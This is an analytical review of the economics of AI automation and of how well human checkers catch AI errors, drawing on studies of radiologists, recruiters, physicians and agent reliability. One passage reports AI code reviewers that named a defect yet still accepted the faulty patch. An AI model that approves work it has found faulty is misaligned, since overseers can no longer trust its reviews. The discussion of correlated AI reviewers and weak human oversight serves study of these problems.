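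AI reviewers do not solve this problem in their model. They make verification look cheaper, but if they share the blind spots of the AI that did the work, more faults get through while the firm believes it has checked everything. Measured error correlations support this concern, although a reviewer whose errors are correlated with that AI's still catches some faults.

The disagreement with the engineers is partly about volume. The total value of checking depends on the number of faults, which is the number of items times the failure rate. Engineers usually hold the volume fixed and ask what happens when machines become more reliable, while Catalini and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to grow much faster than people's capacity to check it. Tenfold growth in volume and a tenfold fall in the failure rate roughly cancel out, as they did for the partner. Human verification becomes scarcer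 if volume grows faster than reliability.

But their model goes too far in giving no productive value to unverified work. If each machine step is 99.9 per cent reliable and the question is right, a report that nobody has read is still worth about $99,100 on average. At 95 per cent, it would be worth about $63,000. Without any verification, though, the firm could not know how reliable its machine was.

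But a firm can estimate how many of its reports are faulty without reading them all. If an auditor thoroughly examines 300 randomly chosen reports and finds no faults, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent are faulty. The same sample is enough whether the firm produces 10,000 reports or a million. Catalini and colleagues, who argue that expert verification will be scarce, themselves expect experts to turn to sampling. Sampling works less well for rare disasters, for faults that take years to appear, and for systems that change after the audit, so their argument is strongest in those cases.

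They also expect experts to earn money by underwriting AI's work, which means accepting liability if it fails. These experts can charge for the risk and refuse work that is too dangerous, but an employee who has to sign whatever the system produces may bear a similar risk without being able to do either.

### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, describes this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Public attention focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them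 with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

The Tempe crash fits her argument in part. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver was later charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had more control than the term suggests, since the NTSB thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision. But she had no control over the software, the delay before braking or Uber's decision to remove the second operator.

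Blame can therefore grow even when a person's care makes less difference. If each machine step is 99.9 per cent reliable and a partner catches 80 per cent of faults, the firm sends out about two faulty reports in every 1,000. The partner has signed both, although the errors arose in the machine steps.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable while shifting responsibility to front-line staff. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

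To meet that standard, the consulting firm would need to measure how many faults its partner catches. Ordinary work would provide little evidence, because if each machine step is correct 99.9 per cent of the time, the partner would have to read about 5,600 drafts to encounter 50 faulty ones. The firm would instead have to plant faults in some drafts and count how many the partner found.

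## How strongly tasks in real jobs depend on one another

Autor's argument about human links and Gans and Goldfarb's focus effect both assume that the tasks in a job are strong complements. The size of both effects and the loss when a small task fails depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

The table uses the earlier example of a firm that frames questions and drafts answers. The two tasks start with equal shares of revenue, then drafting grows tenfold while framing stays the same.

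| σ | Value of one more unit of framing, compared with before | Framing's share of revenue | Most that finished work can reach with unlimited drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 99.5% | 1.3 times its old level |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 91% | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 3.5 times | 73% | 5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 50% | No limit |
| 1.5 | 2.5 times | 32% | No limit |

An extra unit of framing becomes more valuable in every row, even when σ is above 1, but framing's share of the revenue grows only when σ is below 1. Very strong complementarity limits how much the people who do the framing can gain. When σ is 0.3, they account for nearly all the revenue, but finished work can grow by only about a third, so there is little extra revenue to share.

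### What economists have estimated

Jones and Tonetti base their preferred σ of 0.3 on estimates of a related number, the elasticity between capital and labour, which measures how far firms shift from people to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, estimates it at about 0.4 to 0.5 in American industries. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimate it at 0.5 to 0.7. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 when they corrected for publication bias and two problems of method, including reliance on differences between countries.

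Some well-known estimates are above 1. Oberfield and Raval list 1.25 from Karabarbounis and Neiman, which relies on differences between countries, and 1.3 to 1.6 from Piketty. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* finds that, in a panel of European countries, traditional capital complements labour, but information technology and intellectual property together substitute for it. This finding is harder to dismiss than Piketty's because AI is more like software than like traditional capital.

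These numbers are estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, not of σ. When wages rise, a firm can rely more on the tasks that machines already do, or it can move more tasks from people to machines. The elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, but σ includes only the first, so Jones and Tonetti treat that elasticity as an upper limit on σ. If the elasticity is 0.5, σ must be lower than 0.5. If it is above 1, as Jerbashian finds for information technology, the tasks could still be either complements or substitutes.

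Jones and Tonetti also look at the share of income that goes to computers in American private business. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace everything else, its share should have grown as it became cheaper. But the share also rises when computers take over new tasks, which may have happened quickly in the late 1990s and more slowly afterwards. The share alone therefore cannot determine σ.

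In their accounts, the productivity attributed to capital in private business fell by 1.0 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023, while that attributed to labour rose by 2.3 per cent. It is unlikely that machines got worse. If tasks are complements, automation can produce this pattern by spreading machines over more tasks and concentrating people on fewer, which is the focus effect on the scale of a whole economy. If tasks were substitutes, the same formula implies that automation would have raised capital's productivity. Young finds a similar trade-off between the two productivities and suggests that the movement of tasks might explain it.

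### From an industry to a single job

Even a perfect estimate for the consulting industry would not show how tasks combine in one consultant's job. Suppose the industry sells tailored reports, which each take three units of framing and one of drafting, and standard reports, which each take one of framing and three of drafting. These proportions are fixed, so σ is zero within each report. Clients buy 100 of each, which takes 400 units of framing and 400 of drafting in total.

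The price of drafting then halves. Standard reports become cheaper relative to tailored ones, and clients buy 150 standard reports and 50 tailored ones. The industry now uses 300 units of framing and 500 of drafting. An economist who had only these totals would calculate an elasticity of about 0.74, although all the substitution came from clients changing what they bought.

*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a forum post about the growth effects of AI, applies this reasoning to remote and non-remote work. If two firms use different mixes of remote and non-remote work, the overall elasticity is a weighted average, so a high value does not rule out a bottleneck inside one of the firms. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy can have an elasticity of 1 even if each producer uses inputs in fixed proportions.

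The estimates also concern amounts of work, so they are little help with Kremer's formula, which concerns its quality.

### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, took nearly a century to automate the connecting of calls, which operators originally did by hand. The mechanical switch dates from March 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced the last local operators, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978.

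AT&T had good reason to automate switching quickly. Connecting calls by hand became much harder as cities grew, because 100 subscribers can form 4,950 pairs and 100,000 can form about five billion. By the 1920s the company was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half its workers were operators. Its managers had known about the limits of manual switching since the 1900s, when they were testing automatic equipment.

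But almost everything else in the business depended on the operators, including the equipment, prices, accounting, billing and dealings with customers. For example, an operator who connects a long-distance call can write down whom to charge, while a machine needs some other way to keep the record. AT&T had to adapt the switches and the rest of the business to each other. Feigenbaum and Gross note that automatic washers and dryers, by contrast, could replace laundry workers with few other changes.

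This dependence explains the delay in the 30 years before 1919 better than the delay in the 59 years after. Once AT&T knew what it had to change, the main obstacle was the size of local exchanges, because automatic switching saved a lot of money in a big city and very little in a village. The Depression and the Second World War slowed adoption, but not long enough to explain the delay. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which could have weakened its interest in saving money, though Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation encouraged investment in equipment.

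Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities that adopted automatic telephone switching between 1910 and 1940 had far fewer operators but more electrical engineers, mechanics, managers and service inspectors. Each manager also supervised fewer people. Much of the remaining human work was looking after the new system, which required different skills from connecting calls.

The tasks at AT&T clearly depended on one another, but mostly in that they had to fit together. That makes automation slow and expensive, but it doesn't show the kind of dependence in Kremer's formula, where a slightly better operator would make the accounts department's work more valuable.

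Links between tasks across the company had protected the operators' jobs for decades, but once a machine connected the calls, the operators had too few other tasks to keep those jobs. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) use automatic switching as an example of a technology that does most of an occupation's tasks and therefore sharply reduces the demand for its workers.

### Jobs in which AI affects only a few tasks

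Liu and colleagues contrast the telephone switch with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists, who can then spend more time on everything else. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this difference affects employment, using 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job advertisements from publicly traded companies. The researchers extracted more than a million uses of AI from the profiles of people who build AI systems for their employers, then matched those uses by wording to the tasks of each occupation.

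This gave them two measures for each job: the average exposure of its tasks to AI, and the concentration of that exposure, which is its variance across tasks. Say a clerk and an analyst each have five equally important tasks. The clerk's exposure is 0.2 on every task, while the analyst's is 1 on one task and zero on the rest. Both average 0.2, but the concentration is zero for the clerk and 0.16 for the analyst.

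Companies that adopt AI differ from others in many ways, so Hampole and colleagues used a difference that companies had not chosen in order to adopt AI, which was how many AI specialists came out of the universities where they had usually recruited. A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced a job's share of its company's employment by about 14.5 per cent over five years, while a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5 per cent.

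The two measures tend to rise together, so the most exposed workers often had other tasks to turn to. Within companies, employment in highly exposed jobs fell by only about 3.1 per cent relative to the least exposed jobs. Companies that adopted AI also grew faster, which slightly more than offset the fall.

Gans and Goldfarb would expect concentrated exposure to do less harm, but the result is weaker evidence for strong complementarity than it appears. In Hampole and colleagues' model, concentration changes employment by approximately:

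ζ / (2β) × η² × C

Here C is the concentration, ζ is how strongly people respond to pay when choosing jobs, and a low β means they can easily move effort between tasks. η is how much an improvement in the technology for one task changes the pay for that task relative to the others. Because η is squared, the effect is positive whether people move their time away from the exposed tasks or towards them.

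Hampole and colleagues also found that employers' demand for the skills tied to a task fell by about 2 per cent over five years for each standard deviation of exposure. In the model, people move away from exposed tasks if AI can replace a person within a task more easily than one task can replace another. That could be true whether σ is 0.3 or 1.5. Hampole and colleagues assume this ordering and do not estimate σ within jobs. Their data end in 2023 and cover very little use of generative AI.

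Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, project how generative AI will affect wages. In their model, when a machine takes over one task, the remaining tasks become more important and a worker's pay depends more on skill at them. They project that moderate exposure benefits workers on average. Because the remaining work becomes more important in the model itself, the projection cannot test whether this happens in real jobs.

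### When machines take the easy tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes. They assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. If automation removes the easier tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, fewer people qualify for it and wages rise. Removing the harder tasks has the opposite effects.

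Their main example is two kinds of clerk who did many routine tasks that computers could do. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost some of their more skilled tasks, such as flagging items below a government support price, and were left with counting, stocking and weighing. The table shows American employment and typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation.

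| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To see whether this held more widely, Autor and Thompson compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and followed wages and employment in 303 occupations. They judged a task's expertise by its vocabulary, assuming that rare, field-specific words indicate specialised knowledge. Relative wages rose and employment fell in occupations that lost inexpert tasks, while the reverse happened in occupations that lost expert ones. The number of tasks mattered separately from their expertise, since employment fell in occupations that lost tasks but wages did not.

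Part of the rise in pay reflects scarcity, which can raise pay even if the remaining work has no more influence on the result than before. Average pay can also rise when the lowest-paid clerks leave, even if nobody gets a raise. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting jobs may also have fallen because more productive clerks met all the demand for their work.

In the consulting firm, if AI searches and drafts but a person still chooses the question, the consultant's job would probably become harder to enter and better paid. It would probably become easier to enter and worse paid if AI did the analysis and left a person to check page numbers. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect the current transition to raise the barriers to some elite occupations while opening others to more people.

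### The cost of the last few errors

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run, because each further improvement in an AI system's accuracy takes more data and computing than the one before.

Suppose that people do a task for $100,000 a year. An AI system that would leave half of it to them costs $1,600 a year, and each further halving of their share makes the system 16 times as expensive. If u is the share left to people, the firm's total cost is:

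100,000 × u + 100 / u⁴

The cost is lowest, at about $41,000, when people keep a third of the work. Cutting their share to an eighth would raise the cost to about $422,000, so the firm would be better off with no AI. But if 1,000 such firms shared the cost of one system, the best share for people would fall to about 8 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but Li and colleagues reach similar conclusions for 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations. They estimated the cost of accuracy from computer vision experiments and surveyed 3,778 experts about the accuracy each task requires. Individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate only about 11 per cent of this work, measured by workers' pay, and most of the savings would come from partial automation. If all firms with the same task could share one system, the figure would be much higher, and people would usually keep only a small part of each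 automated task. Many firms already share the costs of general-purpose AI models, so the higher figure may be the better guide.

Work that stays with people is also not necessarily important. Li and colleagues describe people who resolve whatever the AI system leaves uncertain, like the bank clerk who decides the doubtful card payments. The clerk's decisions do not affect the payments the software has already approved, so a better system does not raise the stakes of any single doubtful payment. In contrast, all the machine's work on the consultant's report depends on the question the consultant chooses.

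### Bottlenecks that firms can move

Most of these studies treat the list of tasks as more stable than it is. Jones and Tonetti keep the number of tasks fixed and represent inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, partly because adding new tasks to a model where tasks are complements could easily reduce output. Gans warns that a study that keeps a job's tasks fixed can mistake a fall in wages for a rise, or the reverse. If a hospital gives the scans to AI and divides the radiologist's other work between two specialists, the specialists may earn more because each does what they are best at. A study that ignored the division would attribute the whole increase to AI exposure. Autor and Thompson allow for tasks that come and go, but they track occupations with fixed boundaries from 1980 to 2018.

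Firms can also redesign work to avoid a bottleneck. A consulting firm might offer ministries a choice of ten standard questions, so that nobody has to think of a new one for each report. AT&T's history suggests that such changes can take decades but do happen. Feigenbaum and Gross also give the example of barcode scanners. Shops that adopted them in the 1970s needed new software, staff training and labels from suppliers before they got the full benefit. A task that is essential now may therefore be replaceable in ten years, and σ is probably higher over long periods than short ones.

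AI might also take over the last human tasks at about the same time. Bayesian Investor argues that σ no longer matters once the weak links are not human labour, and that the better questions are how fast tasks are moving to machines and when general-purpose robots will arrive. This is plausible if what AI learns from one task carries over to many others, as it increasingly does. In the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two modelled scenarios, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links. Energy or some other resource may then limit output, but the income from that resource would go to its owners.

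There is also little evidence on how much human work a job needs. If a share f of the work cannot go any faster, output per person can rise to at most 1/f times its old level, however fast the rest becomes. Researchers timed 57 American doctors for a 2016 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* and found that they spent 27 per cent of the day with patients and 49 per cent on records and desk work. If all the time with patients were necessary and none of the other work were, each doctor could see at most 3.7 times as many patients.

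But the researchers timed what the doctors did, which may differ from what the patients needed. The limit would rise to 5.6 if a third of the time with patients was unnecessary, and fall to 2.7 if a fifth of the desk work also required a doctor. Gans calls for records of how long people spend on each task before and after their employers adopt AI, and of how well they do the remaining tasks. A hospital that frees its doctors from an hour of paperwork a day could then find out whether their diagnoses improve.

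## How often people catch the errors that automation passes on

People can make better decisions with an AI system's help and still be bad at catching its mistakes. Most experiments measure how often people are right across all cases, whether the AI is right or wrong, but the value of a checking step depends mainly on the cases where the AI is wrong.

The two measures can differ widely, as they did in an experiment with dermatologists. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*) gave each of 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds, and they could change their own answer. The following results are calculated from the study's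 counts.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

CORA raised the physicians' overall accuracy by 12 percentage points but lowered it by 18 points on the questions CORA got wrong. When a physician and CORA both started with a wrong answer, the physician never ended with the right one. The physicians using CORA were also less accurate than CORA alone, which was right about 88 per cent of the time.

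Let A be the AI's accuracy, f the share of its right answers that people follow, and c the share of its wrong answers that people replace with right ones. Then:

Overall accuracy = A × f + (1 − A) × c

Someone who always follows the AI is right as often as the AI is. To do better, a person has to correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. In a yes-or-no decision with an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, they have to reject its wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they reject its right advice. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the first rate has to be more than 99 times the second.

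The participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) fell well short of this. Their AI adviser was right 75 per cent of the time, and they rejected 39 per cent of its wrong advice and 28 per cent of its right advice. They therefore made the right decision 64 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if they had always followed the advice. If they had rejected the same amount of advice at random, they would have caught about 30 per cent of the errors.

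The same experiment compared several ways of displaying the advice. With one display, people followed 68 per cent of the right advice and rejected 44 per cent of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77 per cent and rejected 35 per cent. Overall accuracy was about 5 points higher with the second display, so a firm judging by that alone would have chosen the display with which people caught fewer errors. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies look only at whether people do better with AI than without it, and do not measure overreliance.

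### What hundreds of experiments measured

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of the evidence concerns something close to a checking step.

People did better with AI than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations on average, so there was no average human–AI complementarity (a person and an AI together doing better than either alone).

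The average combines gains and losses. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. The combination also did worse than the better of the two on decision tasks. It did better on tasks in which people created something, but there were only 34 such results and the gains could have been due to chance.

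In two tasks from one study, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and the participants came from the same pool and used the same interface. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they must have changed more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who know a subject better than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it.

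The same team has since automated this work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI, reads them and extracts the results. By October 2026 the agents had covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. As before, people did better with AI than without it (by 0.53 standard deviations), but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.35). The team checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so the agents may have made errors that nobody has found.

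Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI working alone, so more than nine-tenths of them cannot be used to tell whether the person added anything to the AI.

Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, which fits the distinction between producing and checking. But this compares different experiments, and those that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

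### Radiologists and the AI's second opinion

People checking an AI's work can miss errors by giving its predictions the wrong weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that varied what professional radiologists could see, including the AI's prediction and contextual information that the AI did not have. In the August 2026 version, they report that the contextual information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

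They trace the failure to radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treating it as statistically independent of their own information.

For example, suppose a disease is as likely as not before anyone looks at the scan. The radiologist's reading suggests odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance of disease, and the AI's prediction suggests 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If the two rest on unrelated evidence, the odds multiply to 9 to 4, or 69 per cent, and the radiologist should change her mind. If she treats the AI's 9 to 1 as only 3 to 1, she gets 3 to 4, or 43 per cent, and keeps her mistaken reading.

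Treating the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction as independent does harm when the two agree. If each suggests odds of 4 to 1, multiplying them gives 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if both are based on the same shadow, the AI has added no information, and the correct figure is still 80 per cent. A reviewer who makes this mistake is too confident when both could be wrong for the same reason. A hospital whose radiologists make both mistakes might do better to assign each scan to either a radiologist or the AI than to show radiologists the AI's prediction alongside the scan.

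In other experiments, radiologists trusted AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

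In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of GPT-4's advice affects radiologists' accuracy. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. The ranked list produced no clear improvement, and when its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63 to 80 per cent of the time.

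Radiologists followed 30 per cent of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when these came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25 to 31 per cent when they came without it. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that such reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it had to reason step by step, compared with 75 per cent when it gave a single diagnosis, so better advice may explain part of the gain the researchers found with reasoning. They tried to adjust for this and still found a benefit, but the difference between formats was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

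### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In the earlier example of the partner who bears only a small part of the loss, better machines led to less careful checking. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar idea on professional recruiters. In his model, a recruiter can either make an effort and be certain of the right decision or follow the AI. Suppose the effort is worth making only when the AI's chance of error is above 10 per cent. If the AI has a 12 per cent chance of error, the recruiter makes the effort and gets every decision right. If a better AI lowers that chance to 8 per cent, the recruiter follows it and gets 8 per cent of decisions wrong.

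He hired 181 recruiters to judge whether job applicants had the mathematical ability for a software job. The applicants' details came from an international survey of adult skills that included their mathematics scores, so he knew the right answers. Each recruiter assessed 44 applications, the first 12 for practice with feedback. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent, or always, and they knew which.

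Recruiters whose AI was 75 per cent accurate spent more time on each application than those whose AI was 85 per cent accurate, and were less likely to follow its advice. They also scored higher on a ten-point scale that combined the decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The worse AI mainly benefited experienced recruiters, who were more likely to think for themselves. With the perfect AI, this habit made them less accurate than beginners.

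Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get better results by giving people a worse AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, disagrees. By his reading of the results, recruiters made the right decision 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the worse AI and 74.4 per cent with the better one. The small difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant on this simple measure. The better AI alone would have been right 85 per cent of the time.

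These figures also suggest that the recruiters with the better AI often overrode it rather than passively accepting its recommendations, but were bad at choosing when. For accuracy to fall from 85 to 74.4 per cent, they must have rejected at least 12 per cent of its correct recommendations, and up to 30 per cent if they caught all its errors.

Collins also points out that the instructions described the better AI more warmly, for example saying that it had performed "very well" rather than "well". That wording might have made recruiters less careful, regardless of the AI's accuracy. He doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would replicate, though he is more hopeful about the differences in time and effort. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people put in less time and effort with a better AI than that they make worse decisions.

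### Physicians who received wrong advice

The most direct way to measure how often people catch errors is to plant some for them to find. Qazi and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

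Physicians with the original recommendations gave the right leading diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those with the altered ones. Their scores on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning averaged 84.9 and 73.3 per cent. Training in AI evidently did not prevent this gap, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

Both averages for the second group mix three altered cases with three sound ones, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the physicians in this group did as well as the other group on the sound cases, they were right in only about 62 per cent of the altered ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, those who looked at a wrong recommendation gave the right diagnosis only about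 half the time. These are rough estimates from a small trial, but they are more useful to a hospital than the published averages.

Errors in real clinics are harder to study because nobody knows in advance where they are. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 16 Kenyan clinics where staff could ask GPT-4o for advice. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations. Clinicians fully adopted the recommendations in 25 of these, partly adopted them in 42 and did not act on them in 48. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

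The figure of 42 per cent probably overstates how much of the harmful advice the clinicians caught. They made no changes in response to the model in 62 per cent of all consultations, so they ignored harmful advice less often than advice in general. Some notes may also have contained the same mistake before the clinician asked for help.

Ignoring advice can also be a mistake. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious alerts and judged 92 per cent of them to be safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 20 per cent of the alerts, and the experts thought that 72 per cent of the clinicians' decisions were not justified. A clinician who ignores most alerts will avoid most of the bad ones, but this isn't a good way to check them.

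In some of the earlier examples, the partner in the consulting firm caught 80 per cent of faulty drafts, which the medical studies suggest may be optimistic. With each machine step 99 per cent accurate, faulty reports sent out would rise from 1.7 to 5.2 in every 100 if the partner caught only 40 per cent of faulty drafts. But the partner might do better or worse than the physicians, because reading a long report is a different task from diagnosing a patient in a few minutes.

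### Noticing a fault and letting it pass

Reviewing code is closer to the partner's job, because the reviewer reads a finished change to a program, called a patch, and decides whether to accept it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers from the Claude 5.5 family on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. The results show two difficulties in measuring how often people catch errors, though they don't give a catch rate for people.

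A reviewer can notice a fault and still accept the work. Claude Haiku, running at a high effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. It may have decided that the software did not need the behaviour in question. Human reviewers could do the same. A partner might notice that the data are two years old and decide that the ministry will not mind. A clearer statement of what the ministry needs might prevent this error, but more careful reading would not, because the partner has already seen the problem.

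The answer key can also be wrong. The AI reviewers rejected 27 patches that the study counted as correct, but in 18 of these cases the reviewer had pointed to a real defect that the official fix also contained. Scoring those rejections as false alarms understates the reviewers' accuracy. Any firm that measures its reviewers against past decisions has the same problem, since some of those decisions were mistakes.

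### How an early mistake stops looking like one

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Each step builds on the results of earlier ones, so if an early result is wrong, the later steps can be done competently and still produce a wrong answer. The results of those later steps will also be consistent with one another, because they all start from the same mistake.

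The table gives three mistakes that an agent could make in the ministry's report.

| Mistake | What the later steps do | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes a question about households to be about individuals | They find studies, data and examples about individuals | Rereading the ministry's request |
| It downloads the figures for the wrong year | They calculate the right averages from the wrong figures | Opening the data file |
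| It copies 14 per cent from a table into the text as 41 per cent | Nothing, because the mistake comes at the end | Comparing the text with the table |

A partner who reads only the draft has a fair chance of finding the third mistake, because it makes the draft contradict itself. The first two are harder to find because they leave the draft consistent. A long, consistent draft may even reassure the partner, since a table, a chart and three paragraphs all support the same conclusion. But all five come from the same source, so together they are no better as evidence than one of them.

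This affects which improvements are worth paying for. Suppose each of nine machine steps makes a mistake in one report out of 100. The partner catches 80 per cent of the mistakes from the last three steps but only 30 per cent of those from the first six, so about 4.8 mistakes per 100 reports get past. If the firm makes the last three steps flawless, 4.2 still get past, because most of the mistakes it has removed are ones the partner would have caught anyway. Making three of the first six steps flawless instead would cut the number to 2.7, although it removes the same third of the mistakes.

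Later steps can also expose an early mistake. An agent that has downloaded the wrong year's figures may find that they do not match a number in a published study, and go back. If each later step has a 10 per cent chance of exposing and correcting a mistake in the first of nine steps, the mistake remains at the end 43 per cent of the time. Whether long chains are more dangerous than short ones therefore depends partly on how often agents reconsider their earlier work.

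### How reliable agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured how steadily agents perform in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The researchers left out 24 other airline tasks because their answer keys or instructions contained errors.

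Each agent tried each task five times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the researchers score the agent's consistency on that task as:

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds every time or fails every time scores 1 for consistency. One that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Consistency remained low even in the newest models. Overall reliability also includes how well agents handle rephrased instructions and technical faults, and how well they estimate their own chances of success. It improved only a little over 24 months, although accuracy rose a great deal. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks, which are more like the consultant's work.

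Low consistency is a problem for a firm that tests an agent once and then relies on it, but it also lets the firm find errors by running the task again. As with two reviewers, this helps only if the attempts do not fail in the same way. Li and Hai's models nearly always repeated their answers when asked to approve or reject something, but two attempts at a long task can diverge at more points. However, two good reports on the same subject will also differ in many ways, so somebody has to work out which differences matter.

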